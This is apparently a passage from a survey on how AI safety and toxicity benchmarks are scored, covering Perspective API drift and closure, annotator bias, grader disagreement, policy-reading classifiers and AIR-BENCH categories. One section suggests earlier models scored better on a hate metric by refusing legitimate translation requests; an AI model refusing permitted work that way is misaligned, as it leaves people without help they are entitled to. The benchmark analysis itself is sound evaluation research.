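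Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a 50% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic.

Label shift makes this objection important. On a perfectly calibrated scale of that kind, a score of 0.5 means that the text is equally typical of toxic and harmless comments, so the score doesn't change how likely the text is to be toxic. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, a comment scoring 0.5 would still have only a 5% chance of being toxic.

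### Unannounced updates

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Most sentences that had scored above 0.75 in 2020 no longer did.

| Perspective score of the full sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
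| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

The updates also changed how models compared with one another. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, included a version of RealToxicityPrompts with 1,000 prompts and five continuations of each. Its developers added models over time without rescoring the older results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24.

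OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic, because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. HELM had been running for only about six months. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the Perspective API updates mattered most in the middle and lower part of the table, where small differences separated many models.

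Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The UDDIA paper copied the results of competing methods from an earlier paper, so the scores it compared came from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs a few months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop. A new method scoring 25% would have looked clearly better than UDDIA's published result, although it would have been slightly worse than the rescored one.

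Many researchers also scored new continuations but kept the 2020 scores for the prompts. This made models look less toxic, especially on the "toxic" prompts. Almost half of those prompts no longer scored above 0.5, and milder prompts tend to lead to milder continuations.

The rescoring shows that Perspective's scores changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the classifier, because slurs and coded language change and because early versions rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Its published definition of toxicity stayed nearly the same, so the shift in scores is better described as a change of scorer than as concept shift. Leaving the classifier unchanged would have kept the results comparable, but it would have become steadily worse at recognising current abuse.

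Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs along with the scores and the scoring date. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set each time and rescoring every model if the control set's scores have changed. These remedies depend on access to the API.

### The closure of the Perspective API

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in another 29. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

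Even before the announcement that Perspective would close, nobody could reproduce the original scores, because Jigsaw never let users choose an older version of the classifier. Researchers could at least put old and new outputs on one scale by scoring them all on the same day. After the closure, they will be able to recalculate averages from published scores but not score any new text. A model released in 2027 can't have a Perspective score, so researchers won't be able to compare it directly with GPT-3 on this test.

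Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected and archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and benchmarks. They released the scores with record identifiers but without the texts, so users have to find the original datasets, and some of the posts may no longer be online. Perspective gives no version number, so the archive records the time of each query. Because the archive covers only mid-2026, it can't be used to recover the scores Perspective gave in 2020 or 2023.

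The archive will mainly be useful for comparing a replacement classifier with Perspective on the same texts. This could show, for example, which score on the new scale corresponds to 0.5 on the old one. However, the match may not hold for the outputs of later models, which can differ from the archived texts in length and style.

The available replacements also have weaknesses, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier under a name that always points to the latest version, so silent updates could change results again. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models, so evaluators can keep a fixed copy. But these models take a written policy as part of their input, so evaluators also have to record its exact wording.

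Replacing Perspective could also remove a circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data, and evaluators then used it to grade the resulting models, so the classifier's errors can go unnoticed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would leave the Hindi word in the training data, and the same classifier would later give the word a low toxicity score in the model's output.

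Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Less documented commercial classifiers may be no better. Perspective also did poorly on the timestamped Reddit comments that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used, with a yearly F1 between 0.35 and 0.51 on hateful posts.

### From sentence completion to requests and summaries

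Gehman and colleagues designed their test for autocomplete systems. Lee and Lee argue that prompts phrased as requests are closer to how people use language models and so allow better predictions of how a model will behave in practice.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real user queries to an open-source chatbot and used them to test classifiers trained on existing toxicity datasets, which came mostly from social media. The classifiers did poorly on the chat queries, which is evidence that chat differs from older sources of toxicity data. The result shows how well the classifiers recognized toxic requests and doesn't measure how safe the chatbot's answers were.

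In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) changed the task in four benchmarks to study the models' outputs. They used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and about 6,500 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of neutral and subtly hateful sentences about social groups. They also used 200 requests for harmful acts from HarmBench and 939 instructions from Do-Not-Answer that a model should refuse.

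Five chat models from 2023 and 2024 first did each benchmark's usual task and then summarised the same inputs. Each benchmark kept its own grader (Perspective for RealToxicityPrompts). The table gives the percentage of outputs that the grader counted as harmful on each task or, for Do-Not-Answer, the percentage that it did not count as refusals.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts (toxic prompts) | ToxiGen (hateful statements) | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench |
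|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.9 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 2.4 | 3.4 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 → 18.1 | 1.5 → 29.0 | 8.0 → 62.5 | 39.0 → 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.9 → 24.4 | 1.4 → 34.3 | 25.1 → 59.0 | 89.0 → 13.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.5 → 17.6 | 0.0 → 19.8 | 2.4 → 44.7 | 17.5 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 3.2 → 21.3 | 0.8 → 28.5 | 3.0 → 34.5 | 31.5 → 29.5 |

The new task also changed the ranking on RealToxicityPrompts. Llama 2 shared last place on the usual task and came first on summaries. The published rates imply only about 220 toxic prompts, of which Llama 2 failed 13 on the usual task and 8 on summaries, so the fall in its rate may be due to chance. The increases for the other four models are much too large to be due to chance.

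Gugg and colleagues see the increases as a safety problem that current tests miss. But they told the models to capture the core intent of the input without leaving anything out. A faithful summary of a hateful statement repeats the hateful idea, and Perspective doesn't distinguish reporting an insult from making one. Whether such a summary should count as unsafe depends on the safety policy being applied.

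The instruction may also explain why Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench moved in opposite directions. A model that writes "The user wants to know how to forge a prescription" has not refused, so it fails Do-Not-Answer, but it hasn't helped with the forgery either, so it passes HarmBench. The results therefore show that a score from one task can't substitute for a score from another, even when the harmful content is the same, not that these models are more dangerous as summarisers.

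Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the inputs to fit four subject areas: finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering. On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average failure rate of the five models was 3.7% with the original wording and 0.8% with the finance version. GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out 39% of the original HarmBench requests, 7.5% of the finance versions and 50% of the sports versions.

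They conclude that classifiers often miss harmful content in specialist language. That is possible, but GPT-4o may also have toned down the insults or turned a request into one for a less harmful act. Only another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, checked the rewritten texts, giving them average quality ratings between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5. Without human labels for the models' outputs, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the graders.

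The four graders also disagreed when Gugg and colleagues applied all of them to the same outputs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.2 for most pairs. Perspective and the ToxiGen grader reached 0.33 on RealToxicityPrompts. Some disagreement is expected because the graders measure different things. For example, a courteous answer to a dangerous request would pass Perspective and should fail the HarmBench grader.

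### Graders on unfamiliar outputs

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments and found signs that it was less accurate on machine-written text. Agreement was 88% on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This was enough for a 20-token continuation but would leave out most of a long chat answer.

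Many evaluators now use language models as graders, and a larger audit suggests that these have similar trouble with unfamiliar outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026), by a team from the Technical University of Munich and Mila, compared four such graders' judgments with 6,642 human labels. The graded outputs were four open models' responses to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, some in their original form and some in adversarial versions meant to get past safeguards.

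People rated each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the labels from outside contractors and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

The graders did little better than chance. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be 50% accurate, their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

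Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the team calculated how often JailJudge, one of the graders, scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one. The result ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the type of prompt, where 0.5 is chance. The scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

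The team labelled only outputs that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, so these figures don't describe a grader's accuracy in an ordinary safety test. People judged 1,437 of these outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags in this sample were false alarms. The selection removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose nine in ten outputs in a test are plain refusals that a grader always gets right, and it is right on 55% of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 95.5%, which looks excellent even though the grader is barely useful on the outputs that matter most.

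Because of this selection, the audit also can't show how often the first grader missed harmful outputs. Its evidence is strongest for difficult cases, especially responses to adversarial prompts, and weaker for ordinary toxicity tests.

Using several graders is not a reliable solution. For some requests, the four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the team kept only the 41 requests easiest to grade. A benchmark made from these requests would give more dependable scores, but it would have a different mix of categories and could leave out the harms hardest to recognise.

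## Annotators and content rules that decide whether a text is unsafe

A toxicity label depends on who assigns it, which rule they follow and how they apply that rule to the text. A change in any of these can alter a benchmark score even if the texts and the tested model stay the same. Some differences between labels are errors. Others arise because people disagree about harm or because a company has rewritten its rules, and more careful annotation won't remove those.

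### African American English in hate speech datasets

In 2019 the Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias in the human labels that developers use to train such classifiers.

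"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019) examines two widely used collections of tweets. Annotators had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

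Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on African American English with those on "White-aligned" English, the program's category for vocabulary typical of white users.

| Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: other tweets wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
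| Larger collection: other tweets wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In the smaller collection, accuracy is higher for African American English, which hides the problem completely. Given a total error rate of 5.7% and a false alarm rate of 46.3%, at most about 12% of the African American English test tweets (5.7% divided by 46.3%) can have lacked the label "offensive". With so few of these tweets, even a very high false alarm rate barely affects accuracy.

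The actual false alarm rate could be even higher, because the table is based on the annotators' labels being correct. If annotators labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier made the same mistake, the table counts the classifier's answer as correct.

The bias carried over to a separate collection of tweets, where the classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave African American English tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. For tweets by people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. These comparisons assume that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found evidence of racial bias in all of them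 (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*).

Some of the bias comes from missing context. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues gave one group of annotators only the text, told a second group the tweet's likely dialect, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. Annotators who saw only the text judged that an African American English tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race.

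The annotators may have been partly trying to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of them were white. Still, the experiment shows that a small change in the instructions can alter many labels. If a benchmark doesn't record what its annotators knew about the author, its definition of toxicity is incomplete.

### Annotators' attitudes

Recruiting more Black annotators may not be enough to remove this bias. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard measure of racist beliefs.

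Black and white annotators gave similar offensiveness ratings to the posts in African American English. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant. With only about 83 Black annotators, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so a modest difference is still possible.

Beliefs mattered much more for the anti-Black posts. The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57), and these scores account for about a third of the variation in ratings. People who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44).

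The paper also reports that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. For swear words, the strongest correlation was with traditional values (0.25).

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservatives gave posts in African American English higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism.

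Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity. Many benchmark developers give annotators a detailed guide, which probably reduces the influence of their attitudes. A guide may not remove that influence entirely, since some of the datasets in which researchers found bias against African American English came with detailed definitions.

The paper's evidence that these attitudes carry over into classifiers is weaker. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those given by people who scored low. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe this part as a pilot study.

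### The DICES dataset

Most safety datasets have three to five annotators per item, too few to show how opinions are distributed. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections with far more. For the smaller one, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 ratings per conversation. The larger one has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States.

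Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of content policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's rating of the conversation was "unsafe". By this rule, 33% of all ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. A classifier that always matched the expert label would therefore score 66% against the crowd's vote.

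The experts alone rated 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone rated 4% unsafe. Random mistakes would tend to produce disagreements in both directions, so this imbalance suggests that the experts had a stricter standard or knew the policy better. The experts wrote the guidelines for raters, so they are a good authority on the company's rules, but not necessarily on what users find harmful.

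The voting rule also affects the result. If 40 of 104 raters consider a conversation unsafe, it is safe by majority vote, but a company that acts whenever a third of users object would call it unsafe.

Large numbers of ratings also show how much chance there is in ordinary labels. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a conversation unsafe. The probability that a majority of three randomly chosen raters does so is

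3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

Three raters would give the opposite label from the whole population about one time in three. With five raters the probability is 0.32, and with 101 it is about 0.02. If developers had new raters relabel such items under the same guide, many labels would change even though norms had not. A researcher comparing the old and new labels could mistake this for concept shift.

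Papers differ on how well demographics explain why annotators disagree in the DICES dataset. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict safety ratings, but *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal in it. Agreement in DICES was low, with an alpha of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was similarly low (0.27) in a larger toxicity dataset, but demographics, especially age, were a strong predictor in that dataset.

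Aroyo and colleagues say that some demographic characteristics matter more than others. Their collection of 350 conversations also has only 13 to 25 raters from each racial or ethnic group. A balanced panel helps check whether groups differ, but people within a group may still disagree widely.

### Safety labels for newer language models

Recent studies find similar disagreement when language models do the labelling. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several models on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. Any two models, even from the same family, gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples.

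The paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This figure is extrapolated from the models' disagreements and supported by earlier findings that human annotators disagree more than models do. Using language models as annotators can make labels cheaper and more consistent, but the labels still depend on which model developers choose.

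Experts can also disagree about what is safe. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* studied specialists who rated the safety of AI in mental health, and attributed their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms rather than demographics. Better training in the rating task may do little to resolve such disagreements, because each expert may already be applying their own standard correctly.

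In some recent datasets, disagreement between annotators can't be measured because only one person labels each prompt. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), researchers used a group of classifiers to select prompts whose average probability of being harmful was between 0.35 and 0.65. They divided this range into six equal bands and gave each band to a different student, who labelled about 320 prompts. All six students had first labelled the same 30 prompts and discussed unclear cases.

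This procedure covers the whole uncertain range efficiently. But if the student who labeled the highest band was unusually lenient, users of the dataset couldn't distinguish that leniency from a real difference between the bands. Giving each student a random mix of prompts would have avoided this problem, and having the students all label a few hundred of the same prompts would have made it possible to measure their agreement on the main task.

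### Meta's policy change in January 2025

Labels can become outdated when the rule changes, even if annotators agree perfectly. On January 7, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The old policy prohibited calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic such as religion or sexual orientation. The new policy kept the general prohibition but made an exception for claims based on gender or sexual orientation, for which Meta cited political and religious debate on these subjects.

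| Invented post | Under the old policy | Under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Prohibited | Allowed |
| "Catholics are mentally ill" | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This is a clear example of concept shift, even under Michel's narrower definition, because only the label changes. Michel points out that if every label is reversed, the old and new tasks contradict each other. Meta reversed the label only for posts covered by the exception, but no classifier can satisfy both versions of the policy on those posts.

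Suppose a benchmark from 2024 follows Meta's old rules and has 2,000 posts, of which 60 fall under the exception. A classifier that follows the new policy perfectly scores 97%, while one that follows the old policy scores 100%, even though it would wrongly remove posts from Facebook today. The effect could be larger in actual traffic, because users may write more posts of a kind they know Meta allows.

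The old labels may still be right for other purposes. Many people consider the first post abusive regardless of Meta's policy, and a benchmark can reasonably use their definition. Its developers need to state which definition they chose and, if it comes from a company, the date of the policy. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

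Meta's change also shows that a definition of harm can become narrower. Developers who update a benchmark only by adding new prohibitions would miss such a change.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns the policy from labelled examples, so its developers have to relabel data and retrain it whenever the policy changes. Developers can instead give the classifier the written policy along with each text. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that work this way. If a moderator replaces the old Meta policy with the new one, the model should change its verdict on the first post in the table but not on the second.

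OpenAI tested the models on inputs that each came with several policies and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. Even the larger model succeeded in fewer than half of the cases. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a model that gets 86% of single verdicts right would get five out of five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent (0.86⁵ = 0.47).

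The result still allows for many errors. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about each text takes more time and computing power. A platform with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may therefore prefer an ordinary classifier, while a model that reads the policy is more attractive when the rules have just changed and few examples exist.

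The main advantage for benchmarks is that evaluators can grade the same stored outputs under the old and new policies. The difference between the two scores estimates the effect of the policy change, provided the grader is equally accurate under both. People still need to label a sample of outputs under each policy to check the grader's accuracy.

### GPT-5.5's score for hate

A grader can also misapply a policy that hasn't changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the model scored 0.868 for hate on a set of difficult conversations. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of outputs that don't violate the relevant policy. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model in the table, scored 0.943, so the new model seemed to fail more than twice as often.

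OpenAI investigated the result and attributed it to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such translations don't violate its policies. A person who asks for a translation of a hateful message may be a journalist, a moderator or the message's target, and the model has to reproduce the hateful content to translate it. Faithful summaries raised the same problem in the experiments by Gugg and colleagues.

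The explanation is plausible, but the card gives neither a corrected score nor the number of translation requests. For GPT-5.5 to match its predecessor, 57% of its recorded failures, or 7.5% of the conversations, would have to be grading errors.

It also doesn't explain why earlier models lost fewer points on these requests. Perhaps they refused more of the translations. A refusal doesn't violate the hate policy, so they would have scored better by declining a legitimate request.

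OpenAI looked closely at a score that had fallen. Developers have less reason to investigate a score that has risen, so grading errors that inflate a model's score may go unnoticed for longer. Checking a random sample of both passes and failures would reduce this problem.

### How label and grader errors limit scores

In a detection test, wrong labels not only lower the ceiling but also shrink the differences between good classifiers. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a classifier's true accuracy is a, its expected score on a test with two classes is

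Score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term appears because a mistaken answer can match a mistaken label. The formula assumes the two kinds of mistakes are independent. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 95% and a detector with a true accuracy of 98% scores 93.2%, so a real difference of 2 points is measured as 1.8.

Annotators' errors often aren't independent, as the tweets in African American English show. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 posts, and its 50 wrong labels are all on harmless posts in that dialect. A perfect classifier would score 95%, while one that shares the annotators' bias and makes no other mistakes would score 100%. Any score above 95% here means that the classifier has reproduced some of the annotators' errors.

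For generation tests, the errors of the grader matter. Let s be the true share of safe outputs, α the share of safe outputs that the grader wrongly flags and β the share of unsafe outputs that it wrongly passes. The expected pass rate is

V = s(1 − α) + (1 − s)β

The table shows what happens when a grader catches every unsafe output but also flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
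| True share of safe outputs | 99% | 99.9% |
| Expected pass rate | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 outputs | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Failures that are false alarms | 66% | 95% |

Model A produces ten times as many unsafe outputs as Model B, but the grader records only 1.4 times as many failures. The false alarms also add noise. Evaluators would need about 5,000 prompts per model with this grader, compared with about 1,060 with a perfect one, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

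More prompts don't help if the grader's error rate differs between models. If it wrongly flags 3% of Model B's safe outputs but only 2% of Model A's, Model B passes 96.9% of the time and Model A 97.0%, so Model B ranks lower even though it is safer. The rates of wrong flags could differ in this way if Model B translates hateful texts on request while Model A refuses.

If evaluators know the two error rates, they can estimate the true share of safe outputs:

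s = (V − β) / (1 − α − β)

In practice, evaluators have to estimate a grader's error rates from a human-labelled sample. If a grader flags 10 of 500 safe outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, which is wider than the 0.9-point gap between the two models.

Many samples are much smaller. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration benchmark on mental health and compared its grader with an expert on 30 items. The two agreed on 77% of the items, with a confidence interval from roughly 59% to 88%. In most disagreements, the expert had inferred a meaning that the teenager in the scenario had not stated.

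Correcting for grader errors can also change a score in an unexpected direction. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three authors checked 76 responses that an automated judge had called unsafe and 76 it had called safe. On average, they considered 12% of the "unsafe" responses safe and 1.8% of the "safe" responses unsafe. The paper concludes that the judge is stricter than people are.

Suppose this judge fails 5% of a model's responses. Removing the false alarms lowers the failure rate to 4.4%, but 1.8% of the responses the judge passed should have failed, which adds 1.7 points and brings the corrected rate to 6.1%. A judge that seems too strict on the responses it flags can therefore still make a model look safer than it is. The 1.8% rests on only four relabelled responses across the three annotators, so the example is better evidence that passes need checking than it is of the size of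 the error.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Developers disagree about what to do when annotators give different labels. Some of those interviewed by Li and colleagues treated low agreement as a fault to fix, while others saw it as a sign that people hold different views of safety.

Reducing disagreement among annotators is most justified when a benchmark tests compliance with a written rule. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same decision from any moderator. Developers can clarify the guide, discuss examples with annotators and have several people label each item. If agreement then improves, at least some of the earlier disagreement came from confusion about the task.

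These methods can also produce agreement by excluding people. A developer who recruits annotators with similar views, or drops every item on which they disagree, gets more consistent labels but a narrower test. Yu and colleagues warn that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. They cite research in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. A single label for such a response favours one group's judgment and leaves no record of the disagreement.

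A benchmark can keep the distribution of ratings instead of reducing it to a majority label. Suppose 45% of raters consider one conversation unsafe and 5% consider another unsafe. A majority vote labels both "safe". If a classifier predicts the share of raters who consider a conversation unsafe, evaluators can score it by the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. A classifier that predicts 40% and 10% has an average squared error of 0.0025. One that predicts 0% for both has an average squared error of 0.1025, although it agrees with both majority labels.

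This approach needs many more ratings. When the true share is 40%, the standard error is 28 percentage points with three raters and about 5 with the 104 raters in DICES. The approach also keeps careless answers. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that separating mistakes from sincere differences needs more work. Asking the same people to rate some items again later would help, because someone who contradicts their own earlier rating is probably unsure or careless. If two people each repeat their answers but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards.

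*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) combines the two approaches in a benchmark for prompts that contain text and images. Annotators judge whether a response encourages harm or illegal acts within the legal and social context of a particular place, so the right label can differ between Korea and Singapore. They consult a written standard for borderline cases within each place, and they can also answer "unsure". The annotator groups are small, with nine Malay speakers and six Tamil speakers in Singapore, so they can't represent the range of opinion in those communities.

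It is unclear how many safety benchmarks disclose uncertainty about their labels. Li and colleagues write that 94% of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues did so. But Yu and colleagues report that 198 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty of any kind, usually in a disclaimer, and their examples include unreliable graders, unstable model outputs and the choice of test items.

Yu and colleagues say that practical efforts focus mostly on the reliability of graders and human labels, through voting and measures of agreement. But they give no separate figure for uncertain labels, and they describe their counts as indicative. The 94% therefore can't show how many developers have measured the error in their labels. Users would need to know that error before drawing conclusions from a difference of one or two points.

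## AIR-BENCH from 2024 to 2026 and the harms named in new laws

A benchmark with perfect labels still can't measure a harm it has no prompts for. AIR-BENCH, a generation test, takes its categories from government rules and company policies to avoid such gaps. The 2024 version has 314 categories, and its July 2026 successor, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), has 335.

The main new harms that governments have named since 2024 concern security, faked media and children's privacy rather than abusive language. The published scores need careful reading, because two of the 14 models got perfect results without answering any prompts.

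### How AIR-BENCH 2024 got its 314 categories

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that public benchmarks often take their categories from earlier research, intuition or common sense, so each covers a different set of risks. It bases its own categories on the list in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which came from a line-by-line reading of eight government documents and 16 company policies. The government documents were two EU laws, the US executive order on AI of October 2023 and five Chinese documents. The company policies came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

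The researchers extracted every risk from each document and merged those that overlapped. For example, OpenAI forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google forbade unlicensed legal, medical, financial or accounting work with its Gemma models. The researchers treated legal, medical and financial advice as shared categories and made accounting a separate category. They did this without language models, which might have hallucinated risks.

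The resulting tree has 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories at its four levels. One path runs from "Content Safety Risks" through "Hate/Toxicity" and "Harassment" to "Doxxing", which means publishing someone's private details.

Only 79 of the 314 categories fall under content safety, which covers violence, hate, sexual content, harm to children and self-harm. Another 132 come from pairing each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, and each kind of discrimination with each of 20 characteristics such as religion or age. If every category counts equally, privacy and discrimination make up 42% of the score. That share depends on how finely the researchers divided these subjects, not on how often the harms occur.

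AIR-BENCH 2024 had no category for the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model could therefore have explained how to steal weights without lowering its score.

### From a new law to a new prompt

AIR-BENCH Live has an automated pipeline for finding harms that the old list lacks. It works in seven steps.

1. A program searches 16 sources, including Congress.gov, the EU AI Office, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the US standards agency NIST. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts policy clauses and translates them into English where necessary.
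2. A keyword filter keeps clauses that mention a concrete harm, such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, and drops administrative text about committees or budgets. A language model then checks that each remaining clause describes something testable.
3. The program removes duplicates, and a person reviews the clauses that are left.
4. GPT-5.4-mini splits each clause into separate risks. A language model takes each risk down the category tree and either matches it to an existing category at the lowest level or proposes a new one.
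5. Another model call compares all matches and proposals with the complete list, in case a suitable category exists on a different branch. A person then reviews the outcome.
6. GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts per category. The larger GPT-5.4 criticises each one, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites it once or twice. A person can choose the best five, but otherwise the program keeps the first five. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-plus translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.
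7. GPT-5.4-mini grades the tested models' answers. A refusal gets 1 point, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0.

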